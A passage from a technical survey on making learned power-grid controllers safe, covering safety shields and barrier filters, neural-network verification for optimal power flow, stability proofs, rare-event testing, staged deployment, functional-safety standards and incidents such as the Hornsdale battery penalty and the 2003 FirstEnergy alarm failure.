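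The test covered eight days, or 3,840 steps. Voltage left its permitted range of 97 to 103 percent of nominal in about two steps (0.05 percent). Each decision took 11 milliseconds with the safety check and six without it. Conventional optimisation needed 11 to 25 minutes to plan one day and sometimes failed to find a solution.

The guarantee in this design is statistical:

P(violation) ≤ P(classifier error)

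If the classifier were wrong 1 percent of the time, the bound would allow up to 4.8 violations a day. The bound applies only to conditions like those used to estimate the error rate. It also assumes the classifier would rate the alternative action as safe, but the system does not check that action before using it.

The test days came from the same year as the training days, so the result provides little evidence about performance in weather more extreme than that year's. Hussain and colleagues also do not report violations with and without the safety check, so its contribution during operation is unclear.

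### Does a shield make safety independent of the learned controller?

With a shield in place, a learned controller survived for 187.6 steps, but one taking random actions survived for only 102.1. This contradicts Malik's description of the shield's protection as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". Hobbs and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that a properly verified safety mechanism protects the system whatever the main controller does, but this holds only if the real system behaves like the model.

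A meter that reads 5 percent too low, like the one in the previous section, breaks the guarantee. When it shows 92 percent, the true loading is 96.8 percent. The barrier condition then allows a reading of 96 percent, which corresponds to a true loading of 101 percent, so the line is overloaded even though the shield has applied its rule correctly.

In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) show how a simplified model can also mislead engineers. They simulated a 39-node grid with five conventional generators and five inverters, then suddenly added 525 MW of demand. Without barrier filters, frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 Hz below normal. With the filters, it stayed within that limit in both the simplified design model and a much more detailed simulation.

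They then slowed the filters' response. Neither model showed a violation up to a time constant of about 12 milliseconds. Beyond that, violations appeared sooner and grew faster in the detailed simulation. An engineer who relied on the simplified model could therefore choose a filter that is too slow for the real grid.

A shield also works only if at least one safe action is available. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped the inverters' power, two inverters reached their maximum and the frequency at one of them went outside its limit. The filter had correctly calculated that more power was needed, but the inverters could not supply it.

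Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, designed a filter for such cases. It changes the existing controller's command u₀ as little as possible while keeping any shortfall ξ in the barrier conditions small:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + κΣξ²

The large constant κ penalizes shortfalls heavily but does not forbid them. In a test on another 39-node grid, demand rose by 15 percent in one second. The filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6 but could not eliminate it. When demand rose by 20 percent over two seconds, voltage collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With the filter, voltage did not collapse during the 3.8-second test, though it still left its permitted range.

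Preventing a collapse is valuable even when the filter cannot enforce every limit, but it is a weaker result than guaranteed safety. The calculation was also slowest under stress. In the severe test it averaged 15.4 milliseconds, within the 20 available per step, but it peaked at 86.9. Preparing the filter for a 140-node grid took too long to be practical. Both this study and Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's tested filters on conventional controllers, so neither study shows how learned controllers behave with a filter.

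A shield that looks only one step ahead can let a controller reach a state with no safe actions, even if the model is perfect and plenty of actions are safe now. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW supplies a town that will draw 95 MW from 5 to 6 p.m., 100 MW from 6 to 7 and 110 MW from 7 to 8. A full 10 MW, 10 MWh battery in the town can just cover the excess after 7 p.m., ignoring losses. If the learned controller sells all the battery's energy from 5 to 6 p.m. because the price is high, loading on the line falls to 85 percent and the shield allows the sale. The line then has no spare capacity to recharge the battery from 6 to 7 p.m., so the battery cannot prevent an overload after 7 p.m.

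The shield has to account for the battery's state of charge as well as line loading. A barrier function based only on line loading would not prevent the early sale, because selling the energy increases the margin on the line. One option is to simulate the proposed action followed by two hours of the backup controller's actions, and accept the proposal only if the whole sequence stays within limits. At about 2.8 milliseconds per step, the rate in van der Sar and colleagues' tests on a small grid, simulating the 24 five-minute steps would take about 67 milliseconds. The check still depends on the demand forecast. If the forecast for 7 p.m. is 100 MW instead of 110 MW, the shield will approve the early sale.

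In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) train a network to estimate long-term risk instead. In a simplified version of their measure, the risk is δᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.99, selling the battery's energy at 5 p.m. has a risk of 0.79, while keeping it for the peak has a risk of zero. Using the network avoids a long simulation at every step but brings back the dependence on training data. They tested the method on emergency braking and other control problems, not on a power grid.

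Engineers can also remove some dangerous choices in advance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) limits a controller to switching actions that preserve structural N−1 security, so that losing one line does not cut off part of the grid. This restriction would rule out the substation split described earlier, which left a generator with only one route to the city, but it does not ensure that the remaining lines can carry the power after a line is lost.

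Reserved margins protect against both model errors and dead ends, but they leave capacity unused. If predictions can be wrong by three percentage points, the shield can cap loading at 97 percent, which leaves 30 MW idle on a 1,000 MW line. During a shortage, that could mean disconnecting customers whom the line could have supplied. *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025) similarly notes that the safeguards in an earlier voltage-control method could waste large amounts of solar power.

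The battery's reserved margin is the 10 MWh it must keep until 7 p.m., which its owner could otherwise sell at the high 5 p.m. price. A shield can enforce that limit, but someone has to decide whether to pay the owner for holding that energy, much as in the Texas dispute over minimum charge.

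## Proofs and tests before a controller is put in charge

A shield acts at the last moment and can choose only among the safe actions that remain. Engineers can reject many dangerous controllers before connecting them to the grid. The evidence ranges from mathematical proofs, which cover every input within stated limits, to trials, which cover only the days they ran.

### Optimal power flow and its learned approximations

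Much of the work on proving properties of neural networks in power systems concerns optimal power flow (OPF), the calculation of the cheapest dispatch that keeps the grid within its operating limits. The simplified "DC" version treats voltage as constant. Like the dispatch calculation described earlier, it minimises total generating cost while matching supply to demand. If node k generates pₖ and has demand dₖ, the operating limits are

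pₖ,min ≤ pₖ ≤ pₖ,max

|Σ Hₗₖ(pₖ − dₖ)| ≤ Fₗ for every line l

Here Hₗₖ is the share of each megawatt added at node k that flows down line l, and Fₗ is the line's limit. The AC version also calculates voltages and reactive power. Its equations multiply voltages together, which makes it slower to solve, and a solver can return a dispatch that is cheaper than similar ones but not the cheapest overall.

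A neural network can learn from solved examples and then produce a dispatch far faster than a solver. An operator could therefore examine thousands of scenarios for the evening before a storm. But the network only approximates the correct answers, and when a dispatch is near an operating limit, a small error can violate it.

### Finding a network's worst answer

Many of these networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input ẑ if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its output is z = max(ẑ, 0). If ẑ always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four linear constraints and a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

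z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ Ub, z ≤ ẑ − L(1 − b)

Setting b to 0 forces z to 0, and setting b to 1 forces z to equal ẑ. Writing every ReLU this way turns the whole network into constraints that an optimisation solver can handle. The solver then searches for the demand that maximises the violation.

For example, a network with one ReLU might set a generator's output to 50 + 1.5z MW, where z = max(0, d − 80) and demand d is between 60 and 100 MW. The generator's limit is 75 MW. When the ReLU is inactive (b = 0), demand is at most 80 MW and the output is 50 MW, which is safe. When it is active (b = 1), the worst case is d = 100, where the output is 80 MW and exceeds the limit by 5 MW. The proof does not cover demand outside the range, such as 110 MW, where the output would exceed the limit by 20 MW.

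A network with 150 ReLUs has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of b, too many to check one at a time. The solver first lets each b take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the violation. It then fixes the variables one after another and discards any group of combinations whose upper limit is below a violation it has already found.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (*Learning Optimal Power Flow*, 2020) used this method to calculate worst-case guarantees for neural networks of that size trained to approximate DC optimal power flow. Demand at each node could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The table shows how far generators exceeded their limits, averaged over five neural networks for each grid.

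| Grid | Average test case | Worst of 100,000 samples | Worst case from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0.24 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 118 nodes | 8.2 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 nodes | 15.3 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the 118-node grid, the worst case equals 23.5 percent of the grid's maximum demand, and the worst of 100,000 samples was less than a sixth as large. On the 57-node grid, however, the solver found that no demand in the range would overload a line.

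However, the true worst case may be larger than the guaranteed one. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the setting of every ReLU that stayed on or stayed off in all the samples, which applied to more than half of the ReLUs. A ReLU that was off in every sample could still switch on elsewhere in the range.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, so it helps to train a network on a wider range than it will work in. On three of the grids, leaving out the outer 8 percentage points at each end cut every worst case by more than 80 percent. This helps little in a storm, which pushes demand to the edge of the range or past it. Venzke and colleagues left out demand above 100 percent because the calculation then often had no solution unless customers lost power, so their guarantees stop at about the level of demand where a shortage begins.

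### Larger grids and looser bounds

Exact search slows down as networks grow, and the AC equations make it harder still. A newer tool, α,β-CROWN, instead calculates linear bounds on a network's output over the whole range of inputs. If the bounds stay within the limit, the property is proved. Otherwise, the tool splits the range into smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. A tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

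In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to these networks on grids of up to 793 nodes. They also trained a second set with a penalty on the calculated worst case. The table gives results for networks that predict the voltage at every node, with power converted to megawatts on the usual 100 MW base.

| Grid | Worst generator violation in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, with penalty | Proven voltage bound, with penalty |
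|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 30 MW | 6,889 MW | 73 MW | 13% of nominal |
| 118 nodes | 148 MW | 7,098 MW | 232 MW | 38% |
| 300 nodes | 370 MW | 17,185 MW | 1,720 MW | 37% |
| 793 nodes | 76 MW | 382,000 MW | 466 MW | 35% |

The bounds for ordinary training are too loose to use. The largest is 29 times the total demand on its grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose bounds and time limits of 100 to 300 seconds. The penalty made the bounds informative. On the 793-node grid, the worst generator violation is between 76 MW, the largest seen in testing, and 466 MW, the proven upper bound.

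On the smallest grid, the tool also proved that no line would exceed its limit. The voltage results are weaker, and Giraud and colleagues accept that a possible violation of 35 percent may be too large for widespread use. They worry less about generators, because software can cap a generator's setting. But if the software cuts 466 MW from one plant's setting, another plant has to supply that power, which changes the flows on the lines.

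A dispatch can also respect every limit and still fail to meet customers' demand. The voltages these networks predict imply a demand at each node that may differ from the actual demand. On the 793-node grid, the match between the two at individual loads averaged 84.9 percent with the penalty and 89.5 percent without it, so the safer network was worse at delivering power where customers needed it. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional calculation, which balances power at every node. The tool could not check line flows for these networks, and they were 140 times faster than a solver on that grid, compared with about 60,000 times for the voltage networks.

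The proofs again covered demand from 60 to 100 percent of nominal, with each load varying independently. This range omits possible shortages, although it includes load combinations that will never occur.

The difficulty also depends on what engineers want to prove. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tested DC networks on grids of up to 1,354 nodes, but it checked only how much more their dispatch could cost than the cheapest one, allowing six hours for each check. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* tackles the harder problem of finding how far a network's answer can be from the nearest dispatch that meets the limits. Its solver reached an exact answer only for grids of 3 and 14 nodes. At 37 nodes, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was still 55 percent at best. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks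 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes AC limits among its benchmarks, so they are now a standard test for verification software.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by adding a final layer that repairs the neural network's output until it meets the constraints, as *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) proposes. In a shortage, this layer would need to be allowed to disconnect customers, because otherwise no output would meet the constraints.

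### Controllers that are stable by design

A frequency controller acts repeatedly on a grid that responds to it, so engineers need to know that the two together will settle. A Lyapunov function can prove this. It is a quantity V, similar to stored energy, that is zero when the grid is balanced and positive otherwise. If V falls whenever the grid is out of balance, the grid must approach balance.

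For a single generator, let x be the deviation of frequency from normal, M the inertia, D the natural damping and u(x) the power that batteries absorb. Then

M dx/dt = −Dx − u(x)

With V = ½Mx², the rate of change is

dV/dt = −Dx² − x·u(x)

If the batteries absorb power when frequency is high and supply it when frequency is low, x·u(x) is never negative and V keeps falling.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, extended this argument to many generators joined by lines. They proved that frequency settles if each controller's response is zero at normal frequency and never decreases as local frequency rises. They built a neural network that can only produce such responses. Its output is a chain of straight segments whose slopes can change during training but never become negative.

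On a simulated 39-node grid, the controller's average penalty, which combined frequency deviations and control effort, was about 11 percent lower than a tuned conventional controller's. An unrestricted network appeared to train successfully but then made the grid oscillate violently. Each training run lasted only two seconds, which may have been too short for the oscillations to add much to the penalty. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) likewise found that learning without a stability constraint could produce unstable voltage controllers.

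Cui and colleagues' proof does not depend on the exact inertia of the grid, which is useful when power stations are dropping out. It does need several other assumptions:

- Voltage stays at its nominal value, and lines lose no energy.
- The voltage cycles at the two ends of each line are less than 90 degrees apart.
- A balanced state exists in which the lines can carry the power.
- Controllers respond immediately.

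Extreme events can break each of these assumptions. In the Iberian blackout, voltage rose until power stations disconnected. When a grid loses enough lines, the remaining ones may be unable to carry the power at any angle. The assumption about delay also matters on an ordinary day. A response of 10,000 MW per hertz satisfies Cui and colleagues' condition at any level of inertia, yet the earlier calculation showed that with a one-second delay it destabilises a grid at ERCOT's critical inertia level. Their controller remained stable in a more detailed simulation that included frequency-measuring equipment, but the proof does not cover that case.

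Frequency can also settle at a dangerous level. If generators, batteries and loads together respond by 5,000 MW per hertz, losing 4,000 MW leaves frequency at 59.2 Hz. That is stable by the proof's definition, but in Texas in 2021 it would have started the nine-minute timer on the relays.

For voltage, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, proved a similar result for inverters that adjust their reactive power in steps. If ε is the fraction of the intended change that each inverter makes per step, their condition for stability is

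ε < min{1, 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²)}

where L is the steepness of the controllers' response and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage. If L‖X‖ is 3, ε must be below 0.2. If switching lines doubles ‖X‖, the limit falls to 0.054, and a controller set at 0.15 loses its guarantee, though it might still be stable. The proof uses a linear model of the grid, so on a real grid it ensures stability only near the balanced state. Yuan and colleagues leave open how near, which is the information an operator would want during a voltage emergency.

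*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) extends the approach to the slower control that returns frequency to normal, again on a 39-node grid. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) extends it to deeper networks by deriving stability conditions for them. Large grids remain difficult. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a learned energy function that its developers prove valid on small grids. On medium-sized grids, they check it only by sampling and regard its validity as "almost assured", which is weaker than a proof.

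### Replayed and invented crises

Engineers can test a controller by replaying past emergencies, even those that no proof covers. A fair replay uses an event the controller was not trained on and provides only the forecasts and readings available at the time.

The records also need correcting, because demand recorded during the Texas storm leaves out up to 20,000 MW from disconnected customers. An uncorrected replay would understate demand in the worst hours. Recorded data cannot show how the grid would have responded to different actions. Chen and colleagues' test of bidding software on recorded prices was still informative, because one gas plant hardly affects the market. But a controller that would have discharged 2,000 MW of batteries at 1:50 a.m. on February 15 has to be tested in a simulator, because the discharge would have changed the grid's frequency from then on.

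Engineers can test a controller on synthetic extremes that go beyond the historical record, for example by making a past storm five degrees colder, extending it by two days or moving it to a holiday. They have to preserve the correlations between conditions such as high demand and plant failures. Suppose extreme demand and mass plant failures each occur on 1 percent of winter days. If they were independent, they would coincide on one day in 10,000. If mass failures occur on 30 percent of the days with extreme demand, the two coincide on 30 days in 10,000. Van der Sar and colleagues also used synthetic extremes when they added line outages to their simulations, which exposed failures that tests in calm conditions had missed.

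A computer can also search for conditions in which a controller does badly. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) trains 12 neural networks to choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. An optimiser then searches for the demand and risk levels at which those choices would cut off the most demand, even after generators adjust to limit the damage. For every network, it found a worse case than the worst of 100 random samples, with 2.6 to 3.6 times as much demand cut off on a 24-node grid and 1.2 to 1.4 times as much on a 118-node grid. The search took about half a minute at most.

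On the 14-node grid, the optimiser raised ordinary demand but lowered reactive demand, which normally makes a grid easier to run. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand led the network to switch off more lines. An engineer writing scenarios by hand would probably not have tried this combination. The search shows that losses can be at least this large, but it cannot rule out worse ones.

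Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real control device to a simulated grid that runs in real time. The simulator sends voltages and other signals to the device, and the device's response changes the simulation. These tests can reveal slow communication, faulty firmware and unexpected protection settings. Damare and colleagues' microgrid test, with its neural network on a separate computer, had some of these features. The tests are slow, since replaying the 70.5 hours of Texas outages takes 70.5 hours. A laboratory can also connect only a few devices, so the tests are poorly suited to finding problems that appear when thousands respond together.

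### Making rare failures common in simulation

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on days when nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling draws extreme conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the real probability of scenario x and g(x) is the probability used in the test, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

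where I is 1 if the controller failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one day in 1,000 is extreme, and the controller fails on a tenth of those days and on no others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would expect one failure and have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. If they make half the runs extreme, they should see about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 4 percent of the true value, compared with 100 percent for ordinary sampling.

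The correction is accurate only if f, the assumed frequency of extreme days, is accurate. If extreme days actually occur once in 300 days, the true failure rate is more than three times the estimate, however many runs the engineers add. The engineers also have to sample every kind of condition that could cause a failure. A test that oversamples cold weather will still provide little evidence about how the controller handles a false price feed on a mild day.

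### How many clean events are enough

Suppose a controller comes through n independent extreme events without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that a controller fails in fewer than one in 1,000 extreme events requires about 3,000 such events without a failure. At ten events a year, that would take 300 years. Texas has had four controlled outages since 1989, and a controller that had handled all four could still have a failure rate as high as 53 percent. In Malik's shield tests, the two-level controller survived all 20 runs with line outages, but its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

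The events must also be independent, so 100 batteries running the same software through one storm do not count as 100 events. A good controller can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 events. After a single failure, it would need about 4,740 events in total to support the same claim.

The bound also applies only to the kind of events in the test. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns more generally that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events, which matter most here.

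### What simulation can and cannot add

A simulator can produce 3,000 clean events overnight, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator. For the real grid,

P(failure) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + P(the simulator is wrong in a way that matters)

If the simulator leaves out something important in 2 percent of real extreme events, even a million clean runs cannot bring the total below 2 percent. Engineers can estimate the second term only by comparing the simulator with real events. If it matched 30 past emergencies without an important error, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. The missing switch in the European grid separation described earlier was one such error.

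Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If a controller empties a battery before the evening peak in one credible run, that is reason enough to fix the controller, even if nobody knows how often such an evening will occur. Simulation is also good for comparing controllers, because engineers can test each one against the same storms.

### Handing over authority in stages

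Staged deployment lets a controller build a record on the real grid while limiting the harm its mistakes can do. The first stage is shadow mode, where the controller receives live data and proposes actions but the existing system keeps control. The table outlines a plan, with illustrative thresholds, for a controller that uses a 100 MW battery to relieve an overloaded line.

| Stage | Authority | Move up when | Move back when |
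|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None | A summer, a winter and five extreme events pass with no unsafe proposal | – |
| Advice | Operator approves each action | Engineers can explain every proposal that operators rejected | An approved action breaks a limit |
| Limited | Up to 10 MW, within the tested range of demand | Ten extreme events pass with no violation | Any violation, or flows differ from predictions by over 3% of the line's limit |
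| Full | 100 MW, then more batteries | Each enlargement passes the same tests | As above, or batteries start to move in step |

The criteria count extreme events as well as months of operation because a year without such events provides no evidence of how the controller handles them. Engineers should set the criteria for reducing the controller's authority before the trial starts, since an owner who has had a profitable year will be reluctant to reduce it because of one near miss.

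Even so, a controller that gets through ten events without failing could plausibly have a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Most of the protection in the limited stage comes from the 10 MW cap, because the reserve that operators already hold can easily cover an error of that size. Moving to 100 MW should depend on both the controller's record and whether the grid could absorb a 100 MW error on its worst day.

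Like a replay, shadow mode cannot show whether the controller's actions would have made matters worse, because the grid never responds to its proposals. Small trials can hide the same problem. In the earlier example of price feedback, a fleet with ab = 5 produced growing price swings. A trial with a tenth of those devices has ab = 0.5, and prices settle. The swings would stop dying out only once a fifth of the fleet had joined, possibly long after the trial had ended. To predict this, operators have to measure how strongly the devices respond each time they add more, and calculate the effect of the next addition at the steepest prices they expect.

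## Redundancy, software changes and manual takeover in operation

A controller that has passed its trials still depends on sensors, networks and servers that break, and its vendor will keep changing the software. Engineers can estimate how often such a system will be out of service and limit the damage when it is. Staff must also be able to run the grid without it.

### Availability on ordinary days and in emergencies

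Availability is the share of time in which a system can do its job. If it runs for an average of F hours before failing and takes an average of R hours to repair, then

A = F / (F + R)

A controller that runs for 999 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99.9 percent. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that allows 8.8 hours out of service.

The controller's annual availability is 99.9 percent whether those outages fall at random or all fall within the ten hours when the grid is under most strain. In the first case, it will be down for about 36 seconds of those ten hours. In the second, it will be available for only 12 percent of them.

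Bad weather makes the second case more likely than chance would suggest. In an ice storm, the controller might run for only 100 hours between failures, and each repair might take ten hours because technicians cannot reach the site. Its availability would be 91 percent. Owners and system operators should therefore record availability separately for hours with low reserves or extreme prices, even though there are few such hours in a year.

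Availability also falls as a system depends on more parts. Suppose a battery site needs its sensors, price forecast, communications, cloud service, controller and inverter all to work. If each has an availability of 99.9 percent and they fail independently, the site's availability is 0.999⁶, or 99.4 percent, which is about 52 hours of downtime a year. If the site can run for a while without the forecast, communications and cloud service, downtime drops to about 26 hours.

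Redundancy means installing a spare. Two servers that are each available 99 percent of the time give

1 − (1 − 0.99)² = 99.99%

but only if they fail independently, and identical software gives them a high beta factor. On August 14, 2003, alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the server running it failed at 2:41 p.m. A standby server took over automatically, received the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. A standby with simpler, different software would have been better protection against that fault.

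### What can fail at a battery site

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, the effects of each failure, how it would be detected and how the equipment should respond. The table gives an example for a battery that trades energy and sells reserve.

| Part and failure | Effect | Detection | Safe local behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: charge reading sticks at 80% | Battery sells energy it does not have | Compare the reading with energy bought and sold | Assume the lowest plausible charge when selling and the highest when buying; offer less reserve |
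| Forecast: prices stop updating | Battery sells before a price spike | Check time stamps and recent errors | Stop trading on the forecast; keep the energy needed for reserve already sold |
| Communications: link to the system operator fails | New instructions do not arrive | No message within a set time | Follow the last instruction until it expires, then ramp down slowly |
| Cloud service: vendor has an outage | All the vendor's sites lose their bidding software | Regular "still running" message stops | Follow a stored schedule |
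| Controller: program freezes | Battery repeats its last command until it is empty or full | Separate timer that the controller must keep resetting | Separate device takes over and ramps output to zero |
| Inverter: one of ten units trips | Site can deliver only 90% of its power | Compare output with the instruction | Isolate the unit and reduce offers |

In most of these cases the battery can keep responding to grid frequency, because that needs only a local frequency meter and a working inverter. Stopping immediately can be unsafe, because a vendor's outage could then shut down a fleet of discharging batteries together. Ramping down gradually gives other plants time to replace the batteries' output.

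Engineers often rank failures by scoring their severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. A blown fuse that sets off an alarm might score 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. A wrong setting that stays hidden until an emergency might score 8 × 2 × 9 = 144, even though it is rarer. A weekly test that lowered the wrong setting's detection score to 3 would cut its total to 48.

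The scores are judgements that depend on the conditions the engineers have in mind. Losing the cloud service might rate 2 for severity on a mild afternoon and 9 when reserves are short. The engineers also assess failures one at a time, whereas a storm can disable a sensor, a communications link and an inverter together.

### Functional safety and learned software

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as disconnecting an overheating battery, level 1 requires a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

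Rarely used equipment can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the equipment at intervals of T, the average probability that it will fail when needed is about

λT / 2

If one hidden fault occurs every five years, an annual test gives a probability of 10 percent, only at the edge of level 1. A weekly test gives 0.2 percent, which is within the range for level 2, but certification also requires evidence about how engineers designed the system.

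The formula suits faults that occur at random, such as a worn relay. Software does not wear out, but any mistake in it is present from installation and causes a failure whenever the conditions that expose it arise. IEC 61508 therefore regulates how engineers develop software, with written requirements, traceable designs, reviews and tests that become stricter at each higher level.

Learned software fits this process badly. A neural network learns its rule as a set of weights, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it. Running every line in a test proves little, because a network performs much the same arithmetic for every input. Retraining can change all the weights at once, so evidence about the previous version is weaker support for the new one. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at level 2 or above.

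Test results cannot easily replace that evidence either. By the earlier calculation for clean records, a system would have to handle about 300 emergencies without a failure to show that it meets even the level 2 threshold.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on AI in safety functions. It distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also classifies uses by how directly the AI affects a safety function. The report sets no binding requirements, and the two bodies have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

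Keeping the learned controller outside the safety function is the practical choice for now. A conventional temperature cut-off can meet a safety integrity level even if a neural network decides when the battery charges. But IEC 61508 addresses physical harm from the equipment, so a battery that sits safely idle during a power shortage could still meet the standard in full. Its service to the grid therefore needs separate targets and tests.

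### The Hornsdale battery

For nearly four months in 2019, the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery in South Australia, sold reserve that it could not fully deliver. The facts that the owner and the regulator agreed on appear in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022).

The reserve was meant to respond automatically when frequency left its normal range of 49.85 to 50.15 Hz. (Australia's grid runs at 50 Hz.) A setting called droop determined how strongly the battery responded, with a smaller percentage meaning a stronger response. The court's figures fit the formula

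P = 100 MW × (49.85 − f) / (50 × droop)

where f is the frequency after a fall. The owner had agreed a droop of 1.7 percent with the system operator, AEMO, which gives 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. At 10:05 a.m. on July 23, Tesla, which helped to operate the site, updated the battery's firmware. The update changed droop to 3.7 percent, which gives only 19 MW.

The owner did not change its offers. Over the following months, AEMO sent the battery 185,738 dispatch instructions for reserve that it could not fully provide, about 94 percent of all the reserve instructions the battery received. Nobody noticed, because this kind of reserve is mostly on standby until something goes wrong.

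On October 9 the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland tripped and grid frequency fell. The battery could provide no more than 46 percent of the fast reserve it had sold. Its reduced response still helped frequency recover, and the court found no actual loss or damage. After analysing the event, AEMO told the owner about the shortfall on November 12. Tesla corrected the setting at 5:10 p.m. on November 14.

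The owner's compliance programme checked the battery's response only after significant grid events. Nobody had identified a firmware update as a risk to the frequency settings, so nobody tested the response afterwards. The owner also did too little monitoring with high-speed frequency data. The battery could not deliver its registered response for 31 percent of the hours in 2019, even though it kept offering reserve throughout.

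The owner received A$6.4 million for this type of reserve during the period and later repaid A$3.4 million. In June 2022 the court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$900,000. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022), the managing director of Neoen Australia said the failure was accidental. The judge took into account that it was inadvertent. In a statement, the chair of the regulator, the AER, called the penalty an important message at a time when many new operators were joining the market.

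This failure occurred because an update changed one number in a conventional controller, which did not use machine learning. A similar fault in a learned controller could be harder to find, because there might be no single setting to compare with the registered value.

### Updating, testing and rolling back

Engineers can compare two versions of a battery's learned controller by running both on the same recorded inputs, including past emergencies, and examining every decision that differs. A new version might change only 400 of 100,000 decisions, or 0.4 percent, but if 300 of those fall in hours with prices above $1,000 per MWh, the update has mainly changed how the battery behaves in extreme events.

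Vendors can also limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it at a few sites first. This works well for faults that appear immediately, but it would probably have missed the one at Hornsdale, where 78 days passed between the update and the power station failure. A better check is to feed the controller a simulated drop in frequency after each update and measure what the battery delivers.

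Ordinary frequency changes can also be used to test a battery's response. At 49.80 Hz, Hornsdale should have supplied about 5.9 MW, but the wrong setting would have produced about 2.7 MW. That is 46 percent of the correct response, the same share as in a deeper fall in frequency, so a small deviation could have exposed the fault if the instruments were accurate enough. After the incident, the owner added automatic checks with real-time alarms and a check at least once a week using any recent frequency deviation. These checks would not show whether a battery has enough energy to sustain its response.

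If a test fails, staff need to be able to restore the previous version quickly. They should keep a signed copy on site, with its settings and data formats, because the vendor's network may be down in an emergency. Rolling back may reintroduce a security flaw that the update fixed, and it helps only after someone notices the problem. At Hornsdale, the owner did not notice the fault for 112 days, and correcting it then took two days.

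Good logs shorten the search for the cause of a fault. For each decision, a log should record the software version, the settings, the inputs, the proposed action and the measured output, with synchronised timestamps. Copies should go to a separate system, because restoring a controller can erase its records, as happened at the Polish heat plant.

A learned model can also become less accurate without any update, as customers buy heat pumps or the market rules change. Staff therefore have to track its errors during operation, particularly in hours when the power system is under stress. Retraining may correct the problem, but a retrained model is a new version and needs the same checks as any other update.

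### Taking over by hand

Staff can take over from an automated system only if they know it has failed. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm software stopped at 2:14 p.m. and the operators got no warning. The Register (2004) reported that investigators listed this silent failure among the direct causes of a blackout that left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* attributes the alarm failure to a bug, for which the system's vendor, General Electric, later supplied fixes.

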